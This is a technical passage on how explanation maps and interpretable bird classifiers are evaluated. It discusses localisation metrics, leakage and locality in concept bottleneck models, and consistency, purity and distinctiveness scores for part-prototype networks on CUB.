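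*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which uses only the highest point of the map. If the highest point for a category lies inside an annotation of that category, it counts as a hit. The score is the share of hits over many images. The annotation can be a bounding box or a segmentation mask, which traces the object's outline. The test needs almost no processing of the map, so it can compare very different kinds of map.

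Relevance mass accuracy uses the whole map. If $S_i$ is the saliency of pixel $i$ and $A$ is the annotated region, it is the share of saliency that falls inside:

$$\mathrm{RMA}=\frac{\sum_{i\in A}S_i}{\sum_{i}S_i}$$

Intersection over union compares two areas. It needs a threshold to turn the map into a highlighted region $H$, and then divides the area that $H$ and $A$ share by the area they cover together:

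$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap A|}{|H\cup A|}$$

These measures can give conflicting results for the same map. Suppose a photograph has 16 equal patches and the box around the bird covers four of them. Each of the four has 0.18 of the total saliency, a patch of branch beside the bird has 0.22, and the other eleven share the remaining 0.06. The peak is on the branch, so the map scores a miss in the pointing game. Yet its relevance mass accuracy is 0.72, almost three times what an even map would score. The overlap depends on the threshold. If the highlight includes every patch with at least half the peak's saliency, it covers the bird and the branch, and the overlap is 4/5, or 0.8. At 90 per cent of the peak, only the branch remains and the overlap is zero.

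A localisation score also depends on the size of the bounding box. If a bird's box fills 70 per cent of a close-up, a randomly chosen point lands inside it 70 per cent of the time. The score therefore needs to be compared with that of a random or uniform map.

### Tiling several images together

The grid pointing game does without boxes. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, describe how it works. The evaluator tiles $n \times n$ images of different classes into one picture and computes a map for one of those classes. Despite the name, the score is a share of attribution and does not depend on the peak:

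$$L=\frac{\sum_{q\in T}a_q}{\sum_{q}a_q}$$

Here $T$ is the tile that shows the class, $a_q$ is the positive attribution at pixel $q$, and the sum in the denominator covers the whole grid. A perfect score is 1, and a map that spreads attribution evenly scores $1/n^2$, or 0.25 for four tiles. The method needs only class labels, so it also works for the car and dog datasets. Rao and colleagues use only images that the network classifies with at least 99 per cent confidence, to make it less likely that one tile contains evidence for another tile's class.

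Rao and colleagues found that much of the apparent difference between explanation methods comes from where in the network each method is applied. Grad-CAM usually explains only the layers after the final feature grid, while most gradient methods explain the whole network, which is harder. When the researchers applied the methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them essentially vanished.

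### When an accurate map should miss

A box is a fair target only if the classifier relies on what is inside it. For the woodpecker classifier that relies on tree trunks, an accurate map gets a low score. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the map is wrong or the classifier relies on the background.

Tiling does not remove this problem. In one grid from Rao and colleagues, two tiles contain different kinds of dog. The network classifies each correctly on its own, but in the grid the second dog's features affect the score for the first dog's class. A map that highlights both dogs may be accurate, but it loses points. Fine-grained datasets are especially prone to this, because a grid of four sparrows contains four sets of very similar features.

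DiFull prevents other tiles from influencing a tile's class score by passing each tile through the network separately and giving it its own classification head, the part that turns features into class scores. Any attribution outside the right tile is therefore certainly an error. DiFull also repeats the same class in the opposite corner, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class whether or not the network used it. However, the test requires an artificial arrangement of the network, and it cannot detect a map that highlights the wrong part of the right tile.

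Training can improve localisation without a matching gain in faithfulness. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a ResNet-50 to recognise three types of brain tumour in MRI scans. One is ordinary training, and the other also rewards the model when its Grad-CAM map of a flipped scan resembles the flipped map of the original. Neither used the radiologists' outlines of the tumours.

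With the added objective, the share of peaks inside the tumour rose from 27 to 36 per cent, and the share of saliency from 11 to 18 per cent. Among the faithfulness scores, insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a test that removes whole regions in order of importance stayed at 0.57. The insertion and deletion scores varied by about 0.07 between the five data splits, so these changes are too small to establish that faithfulness rose or fell.

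For pituitary tumours, both classifiers were more than 94 per cent accurate, yet fewer than 13 per cent of the maps' peaks fell on the tumour. Earlier research showed that a classifier can predict the tumour type in this dataset from other parts of the scan. Some of the maps may therefore miss the tumour because they correctly show that the classifier relied on those other parts, although Akter and colleagues did not establish which features the classifiers used.

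### A bird is a large target

In a typical bird photograph, the bounding box is too easy to hit. Suppose the box measures 100 by 150 pixels and the species differs from its closest lookalike only in an eye ring that covers 25 pixels. The ring then takes up 1/600 of the box. A map that peaks on the tail, or on a leaf in the corner of the box, scores the same hit as a map that peaks on the ring.

Keypoints allow a stricter test, but a generous tolerance can hide errors and differences between models. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained a concept bottleneck model on two versions of CUB's attribute labels and measured how far each attribute's peak lay from the keypoint of its body part, in images 224 pixels wide. With a tolerance of 112 pixels, 95 per cent of the peaks counted as correct for both versions. With a tolerance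 of 34 pixels, 42 and 48 per cent did.

Even a strict keypoint test does not establish that a map highlights the right feature, because CUB's annotations do not record which body part separates a species from its lookalikes. A map that points precisely at the beak can still be useless to a birdwatcher if the two candidate species have the same beak.

### Measuring both properties on birds

In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) measured faithfulness and localisation together on CUB. They wanted to know whether a classifier organises visual evidence differently if it first learns from descriptions instead of species labels.

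Kibria and Lafond started from a vision transformer, a network that divides the photograph into patches (here 14 by 14) and combines information between them using weights called attention. They trained one copy on species labels and another to produce captions such as "this bird has a red crown and a black beak", with the help of GPT-2, a language model whose weights stayed mostly fixed. Both copies then received the same further training on species labels. The label-trained copy reached 85.7 per cent accuracy and the caption-trained copy 84.7 per cent. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

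The study used two kinds of saliency map. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights through the layers and ignores the class. The gradient-weighted version also accounts for how the attention affects the class score. To test faithfulness, the study masked patches from most to least salient, as in the deletion test, and then from least to most salient. It filled the masked areas with the median colour of the training images.

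The study used three localisation measures. The background fraction is the share of saliency outside the bird's outline. The keypoint emphasis ratio divides the average saliency in small circles around the keypoints by the average on the rest of the bird. Earth mover's distance measures how far saliency would have to move to match a pattern of smooth peaks centred on the keypoints. The table gives the averages for both kinds of map.

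| Measure | Better | Gradient-weighted: labels | Gradient-weighted: captions | Rollout: labels | Rollout: captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence curve, most salient removed first | Lower | 0.176 | **0.133** | 0.120 | **0.090** |
| Confidence curve, least salient removed first | Higher | **0.772** | 0.705 | **0.782** | 0.714 |
| Background fraction | Lower | 0.685 | **0.614** | 0.612 | **0.564** |
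| Keypoint emphasis ratio | Higher | 1.134 | **1.225** | 1.102 | **1.113** |
| Earth mover's distance | Lower | 0.148 | **0.144** | 0.142 | **0.133** |

Caption training improved every localisation measure. It also improved scores on the faithfulness test that removes the most salient patches first, but worsened scores on the one that removes the least salient first. Whether localisation and faithfulness improved together therefore depends on the faithfulness test. Kibria and Lafond compare averages, so their results do not show whether the better-localised map of a particular bird is also the more faithful one.

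The improvement in the first row is also weaker evidence than it looks. The two columns describe different networks, and the caption-trained network loses more confidence whichever patches are masked first, so it may be more sensitive to masking in general. The gap between the two curves is more informative, because a map that ranks patches well should produce a large gap. The gap is smaller for caption training than for label training, both with gradient-weighted maps (0.572 versus 0.595) and with rollout (0.624 versus 0.662), so by this measure caption training made the bird maps slightly less faithful.

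A larger transformer gave the same pattern on birds, with better localisation and a smaller gap. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, caption training also improved localisation, reducing the background fraction, but it widened the gap, from 0.400 to 0.445 for gradient-weighted maps.

All the differences on CUB are statistically significant, but the test pools 8,646 pairs of images from only three pairs of networks. The effect sizes are more useful. They range from small for the earth mover's distance of gradient-weighted maps to large for the background fraction under rollout.

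The better localisation on CUB is expected because the captions describe body parts and leave out the background. But the pet captions also describe the surroundings, and the background fraction still fell. Earth mover's distance has a weakness on fine-grained data because its target covers all visible keypoints. A map that correctly put all its saliency on the eye ring would score worse than one that spread it over the whole bird.

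### Whether the beak-colour score depends on the beak

In a concept bottleneck model, the name of each attribute implies which part of the image its evidence should come from. A score for beak colour should change when the beak disappears and stay roughly the same when the tail disappears. Researchers call this property locality.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give an example of poor localisation. A model gave the attribute "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4 per cent for a photograph of a bird. After they removed the bird's whole head from the photograph, the probability was still 82.7 per cent. A Grad-CAM map for the attribute highlighted the bird's underside.

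Their concept trustworthiness score turns this into a benchmark. They centre a box of fixed size on the peak of each attribute's map and check whether it contains the annotated body part. They then average the result over the images that have the attribute, and over all attributes. Earlier concept bottleneck models scored poorly. They suspected the cause was average pooling, which blends the features of all locations before the model predicts any attribute. Their alternative compares locations with prototypes, as ProtoPNet does, and predicts attributes from the matches. Extra training objectives keep the feature grid aligned with the photograph. The new method improved the score by a large margin without part annotations during training.

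However, the score depends on the map as well as the model. Ordinary concept bottleneck models don't produce maps, so the benchmark generates them with methods such as Grad-CAM, while the prototype-based model's maps come from its own activations. Some of the improvement could come from the better map.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out the area around an attribute's body part and recorded the average change in the attribute's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then repeated the measurement with the body part of an unrelated attribute masked instead. If a model respects locality, the score should change a lot under the relevant mask and hardly at all under the irrelevant one.

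| Model on CUB | Relevant part masked | Irrelevant part masked |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free concept bottleneck model | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck model | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The label-free version takes its attributes from a language model instead of annotators. A concept embedding model represents each attribute with a vector as well as a score, and the probabilistic version adds an estimate of uncertainty. In every case, masking the beak changes the beak-colour score about as much as masking something else. The small numbers in the lower rows are not an improvement, because a tail score that doesn't depend on the tail doesn't measure it. Filling the mask with the average colour instead of black gave similar results, so the black fill was not the main cause.

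Raman and colleagues also tested locality with an adversarial search, which changes the irrelevant pixels in whatever way moves the attribute score most. They used artificial images of triangles and squares, in which the shape at one position gives no information about the others. An ordinary seven-layer model passed the masking test, as its score changed by 0.50 when the relevant shape was masked and by 0.05 when an irrelevant one was, but the adversarial search changed its scores by the maximum of 1.0. A concept embedding model did better in the adversarial search, with a change of 0.72, but failed the masking test, with changes of 0.38 for the relevant shape and 0.36 for an irrelevant one. The masking result is probably more relevant to bird photographs, where a hidden beak is much more likely than an optimised pattern of pixels.

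Deeper networks did worse in the adversarial search, and stopping training early or penalising large weights did not solve the problem without a loss of accuracy. In a separate test on CUB, which compared photographs that share an attribute but differ in others, training on more varied combinations of attributes made the scores more consistent. This fits Raman and colleagues' theoretical argument that strongly correlated attributes let a model predict one from the others. If most birds with a black head also have a black tail, a model can predict the tail's colour from the head, and training on labels alone does little to discourage this shortcut.

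### Attribute scores that identify the species

A related problem is leakage, in which an attribute's score carries information about the species beyond what the attribute's name describes. For example, the score for "curved beak" might be slightly higher for one species of gull than for another with the same beak. The final layer can use this difference to tell the two species apart, but a user who assumes the score reflects only beak shape would not know this.

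Saralajew and colleagues estimated how accurately a classifier could identify species from the named attributes alone. They gave several simple models the annotators' true-or-false answers for each photograph, using the 112 attributes that most research on CUB retains. The best model identified the species 37.5 per cent of the time, whereas concept bottleneck models often exceed 70 per cent on the same dataset. The annotations are noisy and omit useful detail, such as how red a crown is, so 37.5 per cent is not an upper limit, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

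Part of the explanation is how researchers usually label the attributes. They take a majority vote within each species and assign the result to every photograph of it, so a bird with its legs hidden in the grass still receives a label for leg colour. These class-level labels match the annotators' answers for individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time. A model that predicted attributes only from what is visible in each photograph would therefore score about 82 per cent. The models that Saralajew and colleagues tested scored about 95 per cent, which is possible only if they infer some attributes from the species.

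To find where the extra information sits, researchers trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from the attribute scores alone. With class-level labels, a concept embedding model was 76.9 per cent accurate, but the probe reached only 69.7 per cent. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 67.5 and 52.2 per cent. A probe that used the model's internal vectors closed nearly all of the gap, so the model's decision depends partly on information that the displayed scores do not contain. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, most of the extra information is in the scores themselves, since the gaps were only 3.6 and 1.0 percentage points and differences in training may account for some of that.

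One proposed remedy is to round each attribute score to yes or no, which should remove small differences that encode the species. With labels for individual photographs, rounding lowered the probe's accuracy on the concept embedding model from 52.2 to 38.8 per cent. With class-level labels, it made almost no difference (69.7 and 69.5 per cent), because each species can be identified by its own combination of yes-or-no answers.

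Limiting how much of the photograph each attribute can depend on had a larger effect. Saralajew and colleagues replaced the usual ResNet-50 backbone with BagNet, which computes each feature vector from a small square of the image. They trained on attributes only, with class-level labels:

| Backbone | Square seen by each feature | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
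| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the species information in the ResNet scores thus seems to come from beyond a local patch, although changing the backbone may alter more than the patch size. Very small patches also make shapes and patterns hard to recognise. Training BagNet-33 on species and attributes together raised the probe's accuracy to 55 per cent but lowered attribute accuracy to 71 per cent, so training the scores to identify species made them less accurate measures of the attributes they are named after.

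Saralajew and colleagues regard BagNet-33's 43 per cent as close to the 37.5 per cent that the annotations support. The match is loose, because the 37.5 per cent comes from labels for individual photographs, and the same model trained on those labels reaches only 25 per cent.

### Local evidence from the wrong part

A small square can still be in the wrong place. With class-level labels, BagNet-33 often predicted the colour of the belly, wing or tail from the head. The table gives the share of attribute peaks within 34 pixels of the right keypoint, counting only attributes that were present and that the model detected.

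| Body region | Class-level labels | Labels for individual photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

This bias comes from the labels. If every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, a model can predict all of them from any feature that identifies the species, and a bird's head is highly distinctive. Labelling each photograph individually weakens this shortcut because the belly label then changes when the belly is hidden. It helps little with tails and legs, which are small and often at the edge of the bird.

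Blurring body parts gave results consistent with the maps. With class-level labels, blurring the head lowered BagNet-33's scores for head attributes by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their attributes by only 0.135. In the concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part lowered the attribute's score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than a random blur did. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases, and a user could not tell why from the attribute scores alone.

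This matters because these models often appeal to users who want to correct an attribute and get a new prediction. If the "curved beak" score actually tracks the species, the final layer has learned to treat it as evidence of the species. An ornithologist who corrects the score after looking at the beak may then change the prediction in an unintended way. Saralajew and colleagues tested this precondition for useful corrections but did not test the corrections themselves.

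Some leakage may be worth keeping. Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that when a list of attributes is incomplete, a model may need additional information to be accurate and to respond well to corrections. CUB's list is incomplete, and Saralajew and colleagues accept the argument. An ornithologist might reasonably prefer a model that is right 77 per cent of the time to one that is right 43 per cent. But accuracy gained through leakage is not evidence that the model recognises species by the attributes it displays.

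## Consistency: whether a prototype stands for one body part

ProtoPNet's prototypes have no names, unlike the attributes of a concept bottleneck model. A user who sees a box on a woodpecker's head will usually conclude that the prototype stands for the head, but this is right only if the prototype also marks the head in other photographs of the species. Huang and colleagues tested this in their benchmark for part-prototype networks (ICCV 2023). They count a prototype as consistent if it marks the same body part in at least 80 per cent of the relevant photographs.

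### From an activation map to a score

The benchmark uses CUB photographs cropped to the bird's bounding box. For each prototype, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Enlarge the prototype's activation map to the size of the photograph and find its highest point.
2. Centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on that point.
3. List the keypoints inside the box.
4. Repeat this for every test photograph of the prototype's species.
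5. For each body part, divide the number of photographs in which the box contains its keypoint by the number in which the part is visible.
6. Call the prototype consistent if the result is at least 0.8 for any part.

Let $o_i^{\,j}(x)$ be 1 if the box of prototype $j$ on photograph $x$ contains the keypoint of part $i$, and 0 otherwise. Let $u_i(x)$ be 1 if the part is visible. With $M$ prototypes in the model, the score is

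$$a_i^{\,j}=\frac{\sum_x o_i^{\,j}(x)}{\sum_x u_i(x)},\qquad S_{\mathrm{con}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\Big\{\max_i a_i^{\,j}\ge 0.8\Big\}$$

where the sums over $x$ cover the test photographs of the prototype's species, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds.

Suppose the red-bellied woodpecker has 30 test photographs and its beak is visible in all 30. A prototype whose box contains the beak in 24 photographs scores 24/30, or 0.8, and passes. With 23 hits it scores 0.77 and fails, unless another part reaches 0.8. If the beak were hidden in two of the seven photographs the prototype missed, those two would not count, and the same 23 hits would give 23/28, or 0.82, which passes.

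Huang and colleagues describe the correction for visibility in their supplement. It is necessary because CUB labels the left and right eyes separately and a bird in profile shows only one. However, it can also let an inconsistent prototype pass. If the left leg is visible in only four of the 30 photographs and the box contains it in all four, the prototype passes regardless of where it peaks in the other 26.

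Two of the models in the benchmark share prototypes between species, so their prototypes don't each have a single species to use in the calculation. For ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, Huang and colleagues instead use the 30 photographs that activate the prototype most. For ProtoPool, in which species draw on a common pool of prototypes, they use the species most strongly linked to the prototype.

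### The 2023 results

The table gives the percentage of consistent prototypes on CUB for five backbones. Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from several pieces that can shift relative to one another, and TesNet adds training objectives that keep the prototypes of a species different from each other.

| Model | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
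| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 16.4 | 17.6 | 21.5 | 18.8 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 28.3 | 31.6 | 24.9 | 21.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 48.5 | 40.6 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 44.2 | 40.6 | 61.4 | 46.7 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 48.6 | 46.8 | 63.1 | 62.2 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | **70.6** | **62.1** | **56.5** | **68.1** | **72.0** |

On every backbone, at least two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes fail the consistency test. The examples in earlier papers on these models gave little sign of this, because a few well-chosen photographs can make an unreliable prototype look reliable. Huang and colleagues show one consistent and one inconsistent prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo. The first marks the head almost every time, and its highest score for any part is 0.97. The second moves between the wing, belly and feet, and scores no more than 0.33 for any part.

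ProtoTree has the lowest scores even though the choice of photographs probably favours it, since a prototype should be most reliable where it matches best. Scores also depend heavily on the backbone. ProtoPNet's score doubles between ResNet-34 and VGG-19, so comparing two models on different backbones is weak evidence about their designs.

Huang and colleagues' model is a modified ProtoPNet, and most of its advantage on ResNet-34 comes from simple changes. A different similarity function, an objective that pushes a species' prototypes apart and new training settings raise the score from 15.1 to 52.9. Changing the final layer raises it to 67.5. In ProtoPNet, a prototype of a chipping sparrow's wing can also count against other species, so training discourages it from matching the nearly identical wing of a field sparrow. In the new layer, a prototype affects only its own species, so training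 no longer discourages such matches. The last change adds another 3.1 points by training the deep feature grid to keep the spatial layout of an earlier layer, so that a location in the grid corresponds better to the same place in the photograph.

The ranking also holds on PartImageNet, a collection of general photographs annotated with 41 kinds of parts. ProtoPNet scores between 10.6 and 27.3 there, TesNet between 23.9 and 48.1, and the new model between 34.5 and 55.3. The order is also the same on CUB when vision transformers replace the convolutional backbones.

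### Newer results and whether they are comparable

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, retrained five of these models on DINO and DINOv2, vision transformers that learned from images without labels. ProtoPNet did far worse than in 2023: only 0.8 to 4.8 per cent of its prototypes were consistent, although its best version classified 88 per cent of the birds correctly. In two example photographs, its strongest activations lay mostly outside the bird. Huang and colleagues' model scored between 37.8 and 67.8 per cent for consistency. Zhu and colleagues' own model, which forms prototypes by grouping similar patches of each species, scored between 45.7 and 66.4 per cent. A stronger backbone alone therefore does not make prototypes consistent. The models had three or five prototypes per species instead of ten, but all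 were tested on the same backbones.

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistency score of 50.5 for a model that reserves five fixed prototype directions for each species and makes them compete for every location in the photograph. It follows the 2023 protocol and also crops the photographs to the bounding box. It ranks the model second of seven, behind *LucidPPN* (2024) at 71.2 and ahead of PIP-Net, a part-prototype network from 2023, at 49.8.

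The metric is the same, but the comparison is less strict than the ranking suggests. The scores for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool are the ResNet-152 figures from 2023, while OPAL's main comparison uses ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer backbone. The table also leaves out Huang and colleagues' model, which scored 62.1 on ResNet-152 and would put OPAL third. Carretero and colleagues add that LucidPPN may lead because it trains with part masks from a separate part-discovery model. Their most reliable result compares OPAL with a version that lacks both the competition between prototypes and the rule that each prototype takes its evidence from a single location. Removing both lowered consistency from 50.5 to 40.3, but accuracy by only 0.6 points.

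An earlier case shows how a small change of protocol can affect the score. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) introduced PixPNet and tested it on uncropped photographs, but took rival models' consistency scores from the benchmark, which uses cropped ones. If a bird's bounding box is half as wide and half as high as the photograph, a 72-pixel box covers about 41 per cent of the bird's box before cropping and 10 per cent after. Without cropping, a prototype that stays on the bird is therefore much more likely to have the same keypoint in its box every time. But an uncropped photograph also has more background for a prototype to land on, so the overall score could be higher or lower.

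*From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) uses "consistency" to mean the distance between prototypes from separate training runs, which is close to the Co-12 sense. Its scores are therefore not comparable with the scores in this section.

With those reservations, no later model tested under the protocol of Huang and colleagues has exceeded the score of 72.0 they reached in 2023. Even at that score, more than a quarter of the prototypes do not reliably mark any single body part.

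### A large box and a sharp threshold

The box covers 5,184 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, about a tenth of a frame that is cropped so the bird fills it. Seven of CUB's 15 keypoints lie close together on the head and neck: the beak, forehead, crown, nape, throat and two eyes. A box on the head can easily contain five of them, and only one has to recur for the prototype to count as consistent.

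The test allows a prototype's peak to move a good deal between photographs. Suppose that the beak and nape are 70 pixels apart, with the eye halfway between them. A prototype could peak on the beak in half of the photographs and on the nape in the rest. It would still pass, because the visible eye would be inside the box every time, but a user comparing the two patches would see two different features. A prototype on the tail has less room to move, because the tail has only one keypoint and the nearest others may be outside the box.

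Cropping puts the bird in roughly the same place in each image, so a box fixed at the centre would often contain the breast, belly or wing even if the model could not recognise those parts. Scoring this box would show how much of a model's consistency comes from the crop, much as a random map provides a baseline for localisation.

The threshold of 0.8 also discards information. If every prototype of one model marks its best part in 79 per cent of the photographs, the model scores zero. If half of another model's prototypes reach 80 per cent and the other half never land on a part, that model scores 50. The first model is clearly more reliable, and an average of the best-part values would show this (0.79 against 0.40).

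Chance has a large effect near the threshold because there are only about 30 test photographs per species. If the photographs behave like independent draws, a prototype that marks the beak 70 per cent of the time in the long run has a 16 per cent chance of passing, and one that marks it 80 per cent of the time has about a 40 per cent chance of failing. These errors partly cancel over 2,000 prototypes, but the result for a single prototype, which is what a user would want, is much less certain than the score for the whole model.

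### The same part can hold different features

The consistency score depends only on where a prototype peaks, so a prototype can score perfectly without standing for one feature. For example, male red-bellied woodpeckers have a red crown and females a grey one, so a prototype that always peaks on the head might match the crown's colour in males and the shape of the bill in females. Conversely, a prototype that responds reliably to black-and-white barring can score as inconsistent because the pattern appears on both the back and the wing.

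LucidPPN addresses part of this problem by processing colour separately from shape and texture. For an ordinary prototype, a researcher would have to change the colour or the shape and see which change lowers the similarity. The consistency score also depends on a separate assumption that the peak of the activation map lies over the pixels that produced the match.

Huang and colleagues could report only accuracy for Stanford Cars because it has no keypoints, and Carretero and colleagues limited the metric to CUB because their other four datasets have no part annotations. Where annotations are missing, researchers can pay people to judge the prototypes instead. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) asked workers on the online platform Prolific whether the patches of a prototype showed one concept or several, for cars and pets as well as birds. People can also distinguish two features of the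 same body part, which keypoints cannot do.

### Purity: a smaller patch and the ten best matches

PIP-Net came with its own measure, called purity, which is still in use. *What Do You See in Common?* (2024) describes the procedure. Take the ten photographs in which the prototype activates most, cut a patch of 32 by 32 pixels around each peak, and find the body part that appears in the largest share of the patches:

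$$\mathrm{purity}(p)=\max_i\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x\in T_p}o_i(x)$$

Here $T_p$ is the set of ten photographs, and $o_i(x)$ is 1 if the small patch contains part $i$. If eight of the ten patches contain the beak and no other part appears in more, purity is 0.8. The model's score is the average purity of its prototypes.

Purity avoids two of the problems with consistency. It has no threshold, so a prototype that scores 0.79 counts almost as much as one that scores 0.80. It also uses a patch with a fifth of the area of the 72-pixel box, so the prototype that alternates between the beak and the nape would score about 0.5.

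Purity's weakness is that it covers only a prototype's ten best matches. If a prototype marks the crown in those ten and in half of the other 20 photographs of the species, its purity is 1.0, but it marks the crown in only 20 of 30 photographs, or 67 per cent, and fails the consistency test. A user who looks up an ordinary photograph is likely to meet the prototype outside its ten best matches, so consistency is more relevant to that user. Purity is suited to checking whether the example patches that a model displays for a prototype all show the same thing.

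*What Do You See in Common?* applies purity to a model with prototypes for whole branches of the evolutionary tree, using ten photographs from each species on the branch. The model learns to switch off some prototypes. Purity separates the two groups, averaging 0.77 for the prototypes the model keeps and 0.29 for those it switches off. *ProtoQuant* (2026) still follows PIP-Net's protocol.

### Ten prototypes on one head

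Both measures score each prototype separately, without comparing it with the others. Suppose a model has ten woodpecker prototypes that all mark the head in every photograph. Each has a best-part value of 1, so the model gets a perfect score for consistency and can also get one for purity, even though all ten boxes in its explanation show the user the same evidence.

Such repetition can even raise a model's consistency score, because the head has more keypoints than any other region and is seldom hidden, whereas legs and tails often are. Replacing an unreliable tail prototype with another copy of the head prototype would raise the score but make the explanation worse.

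Zhu and colleagues therefore introduced the distinctiveness score. It places a box of fixed size on the peak of each of the $K$ prototypes of the correct species and measures how much the boxes overlap. For boxes $R_k$ and $R_l$ on photograph $x$,

$$O(x)=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<l}\mathrm{IoU}\big(R_k(x),R_l(x)\big)$$

is the average overlap over all pairs, and distinctiveness is 1 minus the average of $O(x)$ over the test photographs. Ten prototypes on the same spot score 0. If five are on one spot on the head and five on one spot on the wing, 20 of the 45 pairs coincide and the score is 0.56.

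The table shows their results with DINOv2 as the backbone, in per cent. The boxes are a quarter of the image's width.

| Model | Consistency, 3 prototypes | Distinctiveness, 3 prototypes | Consistency, 5 prototypes | Distinctiveness, 5 prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.8 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 12.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 1.0 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 10.3 |
| ProtoPool | 29.8 | **87.6** | 29.3 | 89.6 |
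| TesNet | 36.3 | 41.2 | 58.6 | 81.9 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | **67.8** | 25.7 | **67.8** | 72.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 61.2 | 86.4 | 66.4 | **94.5** |

With three prototypes per species, the most consistent model has a distinctiveness of 25.7, meaning its boxes overlap by 74 per cent on average. This is close to the imagined model with every prototype on the head. With five prototypes, its consistency is the same but its distinctiveness almost triples, so the two scores measure different things.

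ProtoPool's prototypes, by contrast, are well spread out, but fewer than a third are consistent, and some highlight the background. Prototypes scattered over leaves and sky would still score well on distinctiveness. ProtoPNet does badly on both measures. Enlarging the box from 36 to 90 pixels lowers its distinctiveness only from 12.4 to 11.3, as would be expected if most of its prototypes peak at exactly the same location, since boxes of the same size at the same location overlap completely, whatever that size is.

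Carretero and colleagues measure this kind of coincidence directly. If the $K$ prototypes of a species peak at $n$ different cells of the feature grid, their spatial collapse score is

$$\mathrm{SPC}=1-\frac{n-1}{K-1}$$

so 0 means that every prototype has its own cell and 1 that they all share one. It needs no keypoints, and they could therefore use it on cars, dogs, pets and flowers as well. Removing the competition between prototypes raised the score on CUB from 1.7 to 77.3 per cent, and on Stanford Dogs from 4.9 to 93.6. However, two neighbouring cells count as fully different. Five prototypes in five adjoining cells could all mark the head and still get the best possible score.

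### How much of the bird the prototypes cover

To detect prototypes that are distinct but lie on the background, Zhu and colleagues add a comprehensiveness score. It has nothing to do with the faithfulness measure of the same name, which records the drop in a class score. They rescale each activation map to run from 0 to 1, keep the area at or above a threshold $\tau$, and combine the areas of all the prototypes of the species. The score is the overlap between this combined area and the outline of the bird, $M_x$:

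$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x}\mathrm{IoU}\Big(M_x,\ \bigcup_{k=1}^{K}\hat M_k(x)\Big)$$

Consistency scores depend heavily on the threshold, so a score means little without it. At a threshold of 0.6, Zhu and colleagues' model scores 73.6 per cent, TesNet 43.2 per cent and ProtoPNet 7.5 per cent. At 0.8, they score 32.1, 10.6 and 0.8 per cent respectively. The models rank in the same order at both thresholds.

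Whether a higher comprehensiveness score is better depends on the species. A model that correctly relies on a sparrow's eye ring alone scores almost zero, and earth mover's distance has the same weakness. Models that describe the whole bird score higher, which is more useful to someone who wants to learn what the species looks like than to someone who wants to know why the classifier chose it over a similar species.

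### Coverage and diversity

Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, propose two scores that combine these concerns and use body parts instead of the bird's outline. They first match prototypes to parts. If $A_j$ is the highlighted area of prototype $j$ and $M_k$ the area of part $k$, the prototype counts as marking the part when

$$\frac{|A_j\cap M_k|}{|M_k|}>\tau$$

with $\tau=0.2$ for birds. Dividing by the size of the part keeps small ones such as the beak from being overlooked.

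Precision is then the share of prototypes that mark at least one part, and recall the share of parts that at least one prototype marks. Coverage combines the two:

$$\mathrm{Coverage}=\frac{2\cdot\mathrm{Precision}\cdot\mathrm{Recall}}{\mathrm{Precision}+\mathrm{Recall}}$$

Diversity has two components as well:

$$\mathrm{Diversity}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Redundancy}+\mathrm{Imbalance}}{2}$$

Redundancy is the average overlap between prototypes that mark the same part. Two prototypes on the wing do not count as redundant if one highlights the tip and the other a wing bar. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient of the number of prototypes on each part.

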